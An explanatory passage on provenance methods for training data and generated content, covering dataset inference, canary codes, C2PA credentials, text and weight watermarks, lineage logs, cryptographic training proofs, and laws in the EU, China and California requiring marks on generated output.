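The membership signal from one document is usually very small, so dataset inference combines several signals over a whole collection, such as a book, and applies a statistical test. If training shifts a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, testing one document is hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53. With 2,000 suspected documents and 2,000 others, the difference between the groups' mean scores is about 3.2 standard errors.

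This works only if the comparison documents come from the same source and period as the suspected ones. An author could use unpublished passages from the same book, but these may still differ from the published ones because an editor improved only the published text. A publisher can avoid the problem before publication by generating 1,000 random codes and hiding one, chosen at random, in the text. A model that wasn't trained on the text has only a one in 1,000 chance of giving that code a higher probability than the other 999. A difference in dates can't explain such a result, because all the codes came from the same process.

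Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, cite arguments that membership tests cannot reliably show whether a single record was used in training, especially for very large models. They conclude that developers should commit to their data before training.

### Records made at the start

The hidden code works because somebody added it before anyone needed to trace the source. Developers, camera makers and publishers can also make other files traceable with signed credentials, watermarks or logs.

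**C2PA credentials**, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, are signed records attached to a file. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and signs it together with a list of what it did. Anyone can check the signature, and later programs can add their own entries. The record lists the edits directly, while the cost method for images can only estimate them.

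A valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the picture can still be misleading, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. A missing credential is weak evidence of a fake while most files have none, and credentials are easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. Suppose 10% of genuine photographs and 1% of fakes have valid credentials. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by ten, while finding none raises the odds that it is fake by only a tenth.

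**Watermarks** are part of the content, so they can survive a screenshot. In one method for text, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favors green words. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. If someone rewrites half of its words, the expected count falls to 120, which is only 2.8 standard deviations above average, and a detector with a strict threshold would miss it. A 20-word excerpt from the unedited watermarked text would be only 1.8 standard deviations above the average for its length.

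Akgül and colleagues list attacks that remove watermarks and others that steal the watermarking key, which would let an attacker mark a genuine text as generated. Other models can learn a watermark from marked text, and a person can avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them.

Developers can also watermark a model's weights. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that lets each contributor to a chain of fine-tuned models add a mark. A private key selects a group of weights and determines which to add and which to subtract, and the sign of the total stores one bit. Suppose a contributor adjusts 1,000 weights until the total is +10, and later training changes each weight at random by about 0.1. The total typically moves by about 3, so the bit usually survives. Zhang and colleagues report that marks remained readable after several rounds of full fine-tuning,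 and that each contributor could check their own mark without the original model. The marks show who contributed but not in which order, and checking them requires access to the weights.

**Lineage logs** record how people made a dataset or model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what to save, including data sources, labels, every cleaning step with its date and author, training settings and code. Common tools such as MLflow and DVC track versions of data and models, but Vonderhaar and colleagues found them unsuited to recording details such as cleaning steps. They instead used a tool based on the W3C's provenance standard, and from its log they rebuilt a simple statistical model in a spreadsheet. Such a log would show whether file X or file Y came first. For software agents, *Data Governance for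 Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes extending the log from the source data to each decision, action and effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

Developers can leave a dataset out of a log, by mistake or on purpose, and a reader may not notice. Akgül and colleagues address this with cryptographic proofs. The developer first publishes a hash that fixes the list of data, then proves that each training step followed the declared procedure, without revealing the data. Producing a proof took 17 to 31 seconds per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take one machine about five to nine hours in sequence. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proof can't show that the data's licence labels are true.

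Records are more useful than inference when the people who make a file cooperate and the record stays attached. Inference is still needed for older files and for files whose makers have something to hide, but it usually gives a probability instead of a definite answer, and sometimes several histories fit equally well. Investigators can also use each method to check the other. For example, if a signed photograph lacks the fingerprint of the camera named in its credential, they have good reason to look further.

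### Legal duties to mark generated content

Several governments now require marks on generated content. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image, audio, video and text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with some exceptions. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market.

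China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on generated content that could mislead the public, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata, which online platforms must check. Lawmakers moved the start date of California's AI Transparency Act to August 2026. The act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to detect them. The act does not cover text.

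These laws should make marks more common, so a missing mark will be somewhat stronger evidence that a file did not come from a large commercial generator. They will do less against deliberate deception, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often remove the code that adds the mark.
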